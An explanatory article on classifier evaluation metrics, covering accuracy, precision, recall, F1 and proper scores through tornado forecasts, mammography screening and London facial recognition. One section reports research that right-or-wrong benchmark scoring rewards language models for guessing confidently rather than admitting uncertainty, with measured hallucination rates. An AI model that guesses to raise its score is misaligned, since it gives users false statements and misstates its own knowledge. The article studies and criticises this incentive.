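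Reporting accuracy separately for each group is the obvious remedy, but it needs enough cases in each group. A system that is right for 90 per cent of children would still make three or more errors on a group of ten about 7 per cent of the time, so three errors on ten children may be due to chance. A team that wants to know how accurate its system is for a small group usually has to collect extra cases from that group.

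### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

Finley had to give a forecast for every district, but a language model can say that it doesn't know when asked for a fact it hasn't learned. Plain accuracy gives that response no credit, the same as a made-up answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this way of scoring helps hallucinations (plausible but false statements) persist. In one of their examples, they asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Early training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, can be expected to produce some errors of this kind, because a model can't work out a birthday that appears rarely or never in that text. This doesn't explain why such errors persist after later training, which often aims to reduce them.

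Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong scoring gives models an incentive to guess. A correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. If a model has probability *p* of guessing correctly, it scores *p* points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. A model that guessed the birthdays of 365 strangers would, on average, gain one point and make 364 false statements. In their hypothetical example of two models with identical knowledge, the one that always guesses ranks higher on the leaderboard than the one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure.

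When a test gives no credit for "I don't know", a model scores better on average by guessing. This explains the behavior of real models only if developers train and select them to do well on such tests. Kalai and colleagues argue this from the state of the field rather than an experiment, and the benchmarks they examined support it. Of ten well-known benchmarks, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained some made-up content. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better whenever the search finds nothing.

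They propose that test instructions state a confidence target, *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 50 per cent a wrong answer costs one point, at 75 per cent three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three), and at 90 per cent nine. Ordinary accuracy is the case where *t* is zero. As with Finley's misses, the penalty is a cost that someone has to choose. Kalai and colleagues think the exact value matters less than printing it in the question, so that every model plays by the same known rule. They also want these penalties in the main benchmarks. If only a few specialist tests punish guessing, a developer can lose more on the leaderboards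 by discouraging it than the specialist tests give back.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has a benchmark that measures this directly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, which shows how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the correct one.

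The rate varies widely between models of similar standing. In late October 2026, it was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, but 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed often even though its accuracy on the same questions was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2.

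These percentages cover only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of its answers are false. A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last one would have a rate of 100 per cent.

How often a user would meet a false answer depends on both the rate and accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which lets us calculate the figures for Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below deducts nine points for each wrong answer, the penalty that corresponds to a 90 per cent confidence target.

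| | Right | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 65 | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 58 | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 48 | 46 | 29 |

Each penalty ranks a different model first. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on plain accuracy, while Gemini 4 Argon looks poor with an error rate of 52 per cent. But only 2 of those 52 points are false statements, and the rest are questions that it declined or answered only in part. The last column is a little unfair to Claude Opus 5.5, since nobody told the models that a wrong answer would lose them nine points, and it might have declined more often if it had been told.

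Accuracy can also change little when a model's behaviour changes a lot. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92 to 51 per cent, while accuracy had risen only modestly.

A low hallucination rate does not prove quality either. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards. A system that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. In 2025 that score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, because only three scored above zero. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and avoiding hallucination separately, at 10 per cent and 5 per cent of its overall index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

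### When plain accuracy is enough

Accuracy is a good measure when the classes are about equally common, the errors are about equally serious, and the cases in use are similar to those in testing. With two balanced classes, always giving the same answer scores only 50 per cent, so a score of 95 per cent is hard to get by accident.

Error rate is almost enough for sorting mail, one of Leslie's low-stakes examples. Handwritten postcodes contain plenty of every digit, and handwriting changes slowly. Misreading a 3 does about as much harm as misreading a 7, since either way a letter goes astray. But accuracy is not enough if the machine can pass an illegible envelope to a clerk. That takes a few seconds, whereas a wrong guess delays the letter by a few days, so the postal service would want to count referrals and wrong guesses separately.

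Accuracy is also enough to choose between two systems when one makes both fewer misses and fewer false alarms on the same test set. That system has the higher accuracy and is the better choice at any value of *k*. Forecaster B has 23 fewer misses than Finley but 23 more false alarms, so the two tie on accuracy, even though B is the better forecaster if a miss is even slightly worse than a false alarm.

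## What do precision, recall and F1 show when one class is rare?

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of positive cases that the system finds, TP/(TP + FN). Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Finley issued 100 warnings and correctly predicted 28 of 51 tornadoes, so his precision was 28 per cent and his recall 55 per cent. Someone deciding whether to take shelter after a warning needs to know the precision, while recall is more useful to a town that wants to know how many tornadoes will strike without warning.

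F1 combines precision and recall in one figure, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). Finley's F1 is 56/151, or 37 per cent. The table also includes the two invented forecasters who matched his accuracy, and the strategies of never warning and always warning.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 96.6% | 28% | 55% | 37% |
| Forecaster B | 96.6% | 35% | 100% | 52% |
| Forecaster C | 96.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
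| Never warn | 98.2% | none | 0% | 0% |
| Always warn | 1.8% | 1.8% | 100% | 3.6% |

The precision of "Never" is undefined because it raises no alarms, so the formula would divide by zero. Its F1 is zero, although it has the highest accuracy in the table.

Precision, recall and F1 all leave out true negatives. Suppose Finley had also covered a desert and correctly forecast "no tornado" there 10,000 times. His accuracy would rise from 96.6 to 99.3 per cent, but his precision, recall and F1 would not change. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) gives this as the reason F1 suits imbalanced data better than error rate does.

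### Why F1 is a harmonic mean

A forecaster could easily exploit the ordinary average of precision and recall by always issuing a warning. This would give a precision of 1.8 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, which average to 51 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for Finley's forecasts.

F1 uses the harmonic mean instead, which for precision *P* and recall *R* is

2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can never be more than twice the smaller of the two, so perfect recall can't make up for very low precision. F1 also equals the number of hits divided by the average of the number of warnings and the number of actual events. For Finley's tornado forecasts, that is 28 hits divided by 75.5, the average of his 100 warnings and the 51 tornadoes, which gives 37 per cent.

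F1 comes from information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in large collections, where C. J. van Rijsbergen developed it in the 1970s. Almost any search engine that returns 30 documents out of a million correctly leaves out nearly all the irrelevant ones. The user cares about how many of the 30 are useful and how many useful documents are missing. Researchers now use F1 for many other tasks in which one class is rare, such as picking out the names of people and places in a text, where most words are not names.

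Van Rijsbergen also wanted to allow for users who care more about one side than the other. The weighted version, F-beta, is

(1 + β²)*PR*/(β²*P* + *R*),

where β is how many times as important recall is as precision. F1 is the case where β is 1. The usual alternatives are F2, which favours recall, and F0.5, which favours precision. Finley scores 46 per cent on F2 and 31 per cent on F0.5, because his recall was the better of his two figures.

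In terms of counts, F-beta is (1 + β²)TP/((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP). Because β is squared, F2 weighs a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm. A team that picks F2 because it thinks misses are about twice as bad as false alarms is therefore weighting misses more heavily than it meant to.

### More than two classes

With several classes, a team can calculate F1 for each one by treating that class as positive and all the others as negative. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores. Micro F1 is calculated once from the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across all classes.

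The choice can change the result a great deal. Take a scan reader with three possible labels, tested on 1,000 invented scans:

| True class | Scans | Labelled correctly | F1 for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 890 | 98% |
| Pneumonia | 90 | 80 | 89% |
| Tumour | 10 | 2 | 33% |

The reader mislabels ten clear scans as pneumonia, and calls ten pneumonias and eight tumours clear. Macro F1 is 74 per cent and micro F1 is 97 per cent. When each scan has exactly one label, micro F1 over all classes equals accuracy, the share of correct answers.

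Macro F1 does reflect the reader's poor performance on tumours, but it is unstable because ten scans determine a third of the score. If the reader found one more tumour, macro F1 would rise by about four points.

Some systems can give an item several labels, for instance tagging a news story as both "politics" and "health". A team can then also calculate F1 for each item and average the results. Waegeman and colleagues warn that an algorithm tuned for one of these averages usually does less well on the others, so a team should choose one before tuning.

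### Moving the decision threshold

Most classifiers first produce a score, and a decision threshold turns the score into an answer. Every case that scores above the threshold counts as positive. Changing the threshold changes precision and recall without any retraining. Here is another invented test, with 1,000 scans of which 20 show a tumour:

| Threshold | Scans flagged | Tumours among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
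|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 45% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 18 | 50% | 90% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 190 | 19 | 10% | 95% | 18% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 100% | 4% |

Lowering the threshold can only add to the scans that are flagged, so recall never falls. Precision usually falls, because the scans added later are less and less likely to show tumours, but it can rise briefly. If the next scan below 0.9 shows a tumour, precision goes from 9 out of 10 to 10 out of 11.

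A precision-recall curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. A perfect system would reach the top right corner. Random guessing would give a precision of about 2 per cent at any recall, because 2 per cent of the scans show tumours. Whether a given precision is good therefore depends on the base rate. A precision of 20 per cent is very poor if half the cases are positive, but rather good if only one in a thousand is.

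Because of this trade-off, a precision figure means little without the matching recall. The University of Cambridge's *Evaluating AI Models*, a teaching page for researchers, notes that people usually report the two together, and that some use F1 because a rise in one usually means a fall in the other. Evaluators can also fix one and compare the other. For example, a hospital might decide that it needs a recall of 90 per cent and then buy the reader with the best precision at that recall.

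The threshold that gives the fewest errors is often a poor one for finding rare cases. If ten scans each have a 40 per cent chance of showing a tumour, "clear" is the more likely answer for every scan, so a system that minimises errors flags none of them. If four of the scans do show a tumour, the system makes four errors and has an F1 of zero. Flagging all ten would produce six errors but an F1 of 57 per cent. Waegeman and colleagues prove more generally that predictions chosen to minimise error rate can fall far short of the best achievable F1.

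### How the base rate determines precision

Precision depends on the system and on how common the positive class is. Suppose a system with recall *r* and false positive rate *f* handles *N* cases, and the base rate is *b*. There are *bN* positive cases, of which it finds *rbN*. There are (1 − *b*)*N* negative cases, of which it wrongly flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N*. Precision is the share of all flagged cases that are truly positive:

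*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, applied to an alarm. Take a system that finds 90 per cent of positive cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of negative ones:

| Base rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 90% | 94% | 94.5% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90% | 62% | 98.9% | 99% |
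| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 90% | 15% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

Counts make the bottom row easier to believe. Of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and the system finds 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900, which adds 999 false alarms. About 11 in every 12 of the 1,089 alarms are therefore false.

The main reason to prefer precision and recall under heavy imbalance is that accuracy can be highest where a system's alarms are least trustworthy. From the top row to the bottom, accuracy rises by more than four points while an alarm goes from almost certainly right to almost certainly wrong.

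A team can also use the formula to decide what to work on. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, raising recall from 90 to 100 per cent increases precision only from 8.3 to 9.1 per cent, while cutting the false positive rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent instead increases it to 47 per cent. Half the alarms will be right when the false positive rate is about equal to recall times the base rate. For something that affects one person in 10,000, even a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent is roughly ten times too high to reach that level.

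A precision of 8 per cent can still be acceptable, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. Eleven unnecessary blood tests for each patient found may be justified if the disease is deadly, but eleven wrongful arrests for each correct one would not be.

### What the guidance tells teams to measure

Leslie's 2019 guide gives sound advice to use precision and recall for uncommon events, but its explanation is muddled and it doesn't mention F1. It tells teams to weigh two quantities against each other. One is the proportion of the system's correct detections, "both of frequent and of rare outcomes", which sounds like overall accuracy. The other is the proportion of rare events that the system detects, which is recall, although the guide describes it as a ratio of "the true detections or false negatives".

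An official who applied the guide literally to Finley's forecasts would record his accuracy, 96.6 per cent, and his recall, 55 per cent, but not his precision, and so would never learn that 72 of his 100 warnings were wrong. The guide may, however, mean the precision of each class separately.

The Council of Europe proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI*, leaves these measures out of its definition of accuracy but includes them in a risk questionnaire for project teams. Question 47 asks whether the team will choose which metrics beyond accuracy to prioritise and report based on the use case. It lists sensitivity (recall), precision and specificity (one minus the false positive rate), and gives the example of a system where finding rare events matters more than overall accuracy.

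A team that answers no has a "moderate modifiable risk factor", as does a team that hadn't thought about it but might. A team that is unsure must find out before continuing the project, with help from experts and stakeholders where appropriate. Moderate is a fairly mild grade. Failing to train the system's users properly is a major risk factor, and having no human control over a highly autonomous system that could harm people is "prohibitive", which means the team has to stop.

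More recent guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for policing in England and Wales, is clearer than either text. *Precision and recall* (2025) says that these two measures "will usually be the performance metric to use" for tools that predict, classify or recognise patterns. It uses the example of a tool that predicts which postcodes burglars will target, and gives the right formula for each measure. It ends with a formula for "overall performance", which is the formula for F1, though the guidance doesn't use that name.

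### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening is a typical rare-class problem, since most women screened don't have cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists read the scans with the help of AI in one group, and two radiologists read them without it in the other. Recall was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and the AI group did not have more false alarms.

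Finding more cancers with no more false alarms means precision rose as well as recall. If each group had, say, 200 false alarms, and the number of cancers found went from 74 to 95, precision would rise from 27 to 32 per cent. Moving a threshold rarely improves both measures, because it usually raises one and lowers the other. That both improved suggests the AI-supported readers were better at telling cancers from harmless tissue.

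Calculating recall requires knowing how many cancers screening missed, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. These were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The gain in recall reflects more cancers found at screening as well as fewer interval cancers. For every 100 known cancers in the group without AI, screening found about 74, and about 26 turned up later as interval cancers. With 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, an equally large AI group would have about 23. Its recall of 80.5 per cent then implies about 95 cancers found at screening, or 118 in total. Chance is unlikely to explain an 18 per cent difference in known cancers between two large, randomly assigned groups. More probably, the group without AI had these extra tumours too, but nobody had found them yet.

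If those tumours would have become dangerous, the recall of 73.8 per cent overstates how well the radiologists did without AI, because it leaves out missed cancers that hadn't yet been discovered. If many of them would never have caused harm, finding them is worth less than the figures suggest. Recall can't distinguish between these cases because it counts every cancer equally. It also doesn't measure the radiologists' reading workload, which interim results had already shown was cut by 44 per cent, according to a January 2026 report on the trial by the oncology site ecancer.

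### Facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers when a face looks similar enough to one on the list. Almost nobody in a crowd is on the list, so the positive class is very rare.

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, describe six trial deployments that they watched from start to finish. The system produced 42 matches that they could analyse:

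- officers looked at 16 and decided that they weren't the same person;
- officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd;
- of the 22 people they did stop, 14 turned out to be the wrong person and eight the right one.

Eight of the 42 matches were correct, or 19 per cent, and headlines focused on the other 81 per cent. Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition* reports that David Davis, a member of Parliament, told Sky News that the facial recognition technology "was wrong four out of five times". The Metropolitan Police (the Met) put its error rate at about one in 1,000.

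The police and their critics both counted false matches but divided by different totals. Paul Bischoff, a privacy advocate, explained to Silicon UK that the police divided by the number of people whose faces were scanned, while the critics' 81 per cent came from dividing by the number of matches. The police figure is in effect the false positive rate, since nearly everyone scanned is a negative case, and the critics' figure is one minus precision. Someone planning to walk past the camera might reasonably want the police figure, but an officer about to stop someone needs the precision, as does a court judging whether the stop was reasonable.

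The 81 per cent figure counts the four people who got away as wrong matches. If all four had been correct matches, precision would have been 29 per cent. Nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whom officers dismissed, either. The trial does show the effect of human review well. Of the people whom officers stopped, 36 per cent were the right ones, which is nearly double the system's own precision, but most stops were still mistakes.

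In 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that the police's false alert rate, by then one in 6,000 faces, does not show how many matches are true. It cited a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, when the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and gave seven false alerts and one genuine one. False alerts were 0.08 per cent of faces scanned, but precision was 12.5 per cent because only one of the eight alerts was genuine.

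False alerts have since become much rarer. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and wrongly flagged ten people. The same deployments led to 962 arrests. The local news site South West Londoner reports that the rate of false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. These rates appear to be shares of alerts, since 87.5 per cent is exactly seven out of eight. If so, precision, the measure the system's critics had asked for, is now above 99 per cent.

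A British Transport Police trial shows why the choice of denominator still matters. By June 2026, it had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). A Met pilot in Croydon, south London, also produced one false alert after more than 470,000 people had passed its cameras, but it led to 37 arrests for breaches of court conditions alone, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

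| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Correct alerts | False alerts per face | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 7 | 1 | 0.08% | 12.5% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3 million | 10 | 962 or more | 0.0003% | about 99% or more |
| Croydon pilot | 470,000 | 1 | 37 or more | 0.0002% | 97% or more |
| Railway stations, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.0003% | 0% |

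The figures for the Met and Croydon assume that each arrest followed a separate correct alert. The railway trial has the same rate of false alerts per face as the Met's whole year, when rounded as shown, but its only alert was wrong. One alert is far too few to establish precision, but a force that published only its false alerts per face could call both operations equally accurate. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the railway cameras had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

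The Met's precision also depends on what counts as a correct alert. In its response to the annual report, Big Brother Watch (2025) complained that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The watchlist includes people whom the police only want to check on, such as sex offenders under court-imposed conditions. The Metropolitan Police reported that officers at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach. All 30 stops were correct if the positive class is "on the watchlist", but only three were if it is "breaking the law". Either definition is reasonable, but a precision of 99 per cent under the first doesn't mean that 99 per cent of stops catch someone breaking the law.

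So few false alerts also make it hard to tell whether they fall evenly on different groups. According to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, and the Met said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether the Met is right depends on what share of passers-by were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5 per cent of the time, but if 40 per cent were, it would do so only about 1 per cent of the time. The make-up of the watchlist may also matter, because a false match occurs when a passer-by resembles someone on the list.

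False alerts also vary in how much they affect people. The Met says that officers didn't stop four of the ten people at all and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. According to South West Londoner, officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. He brought a legal challenge, which the Met won in 2026.

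The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, which announces that result, cites independent tests at the thresholds the force uses, at least 0.6 and typically 0.64. A high threshold reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed, and none of the figures that the police and their critics exchanged measures recall. Recall can't be calculated from the street deployments because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist passed the cameras without an alert. For the same reason, the railway trial's lack of correct alerts could mean that no wanted person came by or that the system missed every one who did. A test with volunteers on the watchlist, as in the Berlin trial that Fussey and Murray mention, could distinguish between these explanations. If testers record each time a volunteer walks past, they can count the misses.

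## When do precision, recall and F1 mislead?

A team that reports F1 has to decide which outcome counts as positive, and that choice can change the score greatly. Finley's F1 of 37 per cent treats "tornado" as the positive class. If "no tornado" is the positive class instead, his 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado become the true positives, and F1 rises to 5,360/5,455, or 98 per cent. A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would score 99 per cent, so this choice brings back the problem with accuracy that teams use F1 to avoid.

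The rare outcome is usually the obvious one to treat as positive, but developers haven't always done so. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, gives the example of software that labels words as nouns or verbs. "Water" is a noun about 90 per cent of the time, so a program that always answers "noun" has a precision of 90 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 95 per cent for nouns. Weighting precision and recall differently doesn't help, because any average of 90 and 100 is at least 90. Powers found that developers of such software commonly raised their F-scores by making their systems guess the more common label.

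F1 depends on the labels because it leaves out true negatives. In a medical test these are the healthy people whom the test correctly clears, and it matters a good deal to them. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, show how much one score can conceal with three results on the same 1,000 cases, of which 300 are positive:

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
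|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 250 | 100 | 50 | 600 | 71% | 83% | 77% |
| System B | 195 | 12 | 105 | 688 | 94% | 65% | 77% |
| System C | 280 | 148 | 20 | 552 | 65% | 93% | 77% |

If the positives are cancer patients, System B misses 105 of them and sends 12 healthy people for further tests, while System C misses 20 and sends 148. Few hospitals would consider the two equally good. Christen and colleagues therefore advise never reporting F1 without precision and recall.

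### The costs implied by F1

F1 equals 2TP divided by the sum of the flagged cases and the actual positives. Flagging one more case, with probability *s* of being positive, adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*s* to the numerator. The fraction rises only if 2*s* is greater than the current F1, so the case is worth flagging only if *s* is more than half the current F1.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that whenever a system's scores are calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, the decision threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, and so is never higher than 0.5.

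This has an odd consequence for costs. A threshold of *t* makes sense when a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm, so each maximum F1 implies a particular cost:

| Maximum F1 | Threshold that achieves it | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 30% | 2.3 |
| 37% | 18.5% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 5% | 19 |

Tuning a system for F1 gives misses more weight relative to false alarms the worse the system is. Suppose a hospital replaces a poor scan reader with an excellent one and tunes both for F1. Its view of how bad a missed tumour is has not changed. Yet without choosing either figure, it acts as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm with the old reader and about equally bad with the new one.

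When the threshold is set to maximise F1, a patient's result can also depend on who else is in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a 10 per cent chance of being positive is flagged if every other case in its batch is less likely to be positive. In a large batch where all the others have a 50 per cent chance, the same case goes unflagged, because the maximum F1 is about two thirds and the threshold is half that. This may be acceptable for search results, which compete for a place on the page, but it is hard to justify to a patient.

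A system that has learned nothing and gives every case the same probability gets its highest F1 by flagging everything, however rare the positive class is. Lipton and colleagues looked at software that tags medical articles with any of 26,853 subject labels. When the software lacks the information to recognise a rare label, tuning it for macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, makes it attach that label to a great many articles.

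### Hand's objection and F-star

David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, objects to F1 on related grounds. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, rewrite it as an ordinary weighted average of recall *R* and precision *P*:

F1 = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*P*, where *p* = *P*/(*P* + *R*).

The weight on recall, *p*, depends on the system's own results. It is 34 per cent for Finley and, in the table of three systems, 46 per cent for A, 59 per cent for B and 41 per cent for C. Hand and Christen argue that the importance of recall should depend on the problem and the user, not on the system under test. Christen and colleagues compare letting the weight vary between systems to measuring with an elastic ruler.

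They suggest setting the thresholds so that every system flags the same number of cases, which gives every system the same weights. Alternatively, evaluators can average precision and recall with fixed weights, half each if they have no reason to favor one measure.

A defender of F1 can reply that the weights vary only because Hand and Christen rewrote the formula, and that F1, as a harmonic mean, treats every system alike. An average of precision and recall with fixed, equal weights ranks always warning above Finley's forecasts, a mistake the harmonic mean avoids. Comparing only systems that flag the same number of cases also avoids it. The threshold result is harder to rebut than Hand and Christen's algebra because it concerns the alarms that a tuned system raises.

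Hand's other complaint is that F1 has no plain meaning. Precision and recall each estimate a probability, but their harmonic mean doesn't. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, propose replacing it with F-star:

F-star = F1/(2 − F1) = TP/(TP + FP + FN).

Finley's F-star is 28/123, or 23 per cent. On 123 occasions he forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both, and he was right on 28 of them. F-star is easier to explain than F1, but it always ranks systems in the same order, so it has the same blind spots. It also shows how many misses a false alarm counts as when a system is tuned for F1.

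The formula is much older than F1. Gilbert used it on Finley's forecasts in 1884. Murphy recounts that meteorologists reinvented it in 1949 as the "threat score" and again in the 1970s as the "critical success index". Gilbert thought it "falls far short of a just measure", because its value depends on whether the event is common or rare.

Gilbert's criticism applies equally to F1. Flagging every case gives an F1 of 67 per cent if half the cases are positive, 33 per cent if a fifth are, and 3.6 per cent at Finley's base rate. An F1 of 60 per cent is therefore worse than flagging every case on a balanced test set, but very good when one case in a thousand is positive. For the same reason, an average of F1 over datasets with different base rates is hard to interpret.

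### Scores that include true negatives

Several older measures use all four counts and give the same answer whichever class is treated as positive. Peirce's score, published in 1884, is recall minus the false positive rate. For Finley's forecasts it is 0.549 − 0.026, or 0.52. "Never warn" and "always warn" score zero, as does the program that calls every "water" a noun. Powers, who calls the measure informedness, recommends it when the true answers are known and nobody has specified how bad each kind of error is.

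The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the forecasts and the outcomes when each is written as 0 or 1:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Finley's is 0.38. Its square, 0.14, is exactly the measure that Doolittle proposed in 1885.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Finley gave only yes-or-no forecasts, which produce a single point on the plot. Joining that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners gives an area of 0.76.

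| Measure of Finley's forecasts | "Tornado" positive | "No tornado" positive |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| F-star | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Peirce's score | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| ROC area | 0.76 | 0.76 |

These measures are symmetric, but they still imply how much harm a miss does relative to a false alarm. In Peirce's score a hit adds 1/51 and a false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so one hit offsets 54 false alarms. If Finley had caught ten more tornadoes by issuing 500 more false alarms, his score would have risen from 0.52 to 0.54 while his precision fell from 28 to 6 per cent. That trade-off may be worthwhile for tornadoes, but the ratio of 54 reflects how often tornadoes occurred in 1884, not anyone's judgement about harm.

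The Matthews correlation also changes with the base rate. A system with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent scores 0.89 when half the cases are positive and 0.27 when one in a thousand is.

### Proper measures

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) judge 32 measures on two criteria. Seventeen meet both, fourteen meet one, and only F1 meets neither. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), gives the same totals.

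One criterion is that a measure should be proper, meaning that no model can score better on average than one that gives the correct probabilities. Accuracy fails this criterion at most decision thresholds. Suppose a hospital operates on anyone whose risk of cancer is above 10 per cent, and ten patients each have a 20 per cent risk. A model that correctly estimates each risk at 20 per cent flags all ten, and if two of them have cancer, its accuracy is 20 per cent. A model that wrongly estimates each risk at 5 per cent flags nobody, and its accuracy is 80 per cent. The hospital chose its threshold because it considers a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary operation, but accuracy counts both errors equally.

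A measure is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities achieve the best average score. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), is strictly proper. ROC area is only semi-proper, which means that a model with wrong probabilities can score as well as the correct model, but not better.

The other criterion is that a measure should clearly describe either how well a model predicts or how useful it is for decisions, and a measure of usefulness has to include the costs of errors. Van Calster and colleagues say F1 fails this criterion because leaving out true negatives is a judgement about what matters, yet F1 includes no explicit costs.

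F1 is unique because of this second failure. Accuracy, precision, recall and the Matthews correlation are also improper at most thresholds, so a team that switches from F1 to one of them will usually still have an improper measure. Van Calster and colleagues add that F1 is semi-proper when the threshold equals the base rate. That is hard to reconcile with Lipton and colleagues' result, under which it would hold only if the maximum F1 were exactly twice the base rate.

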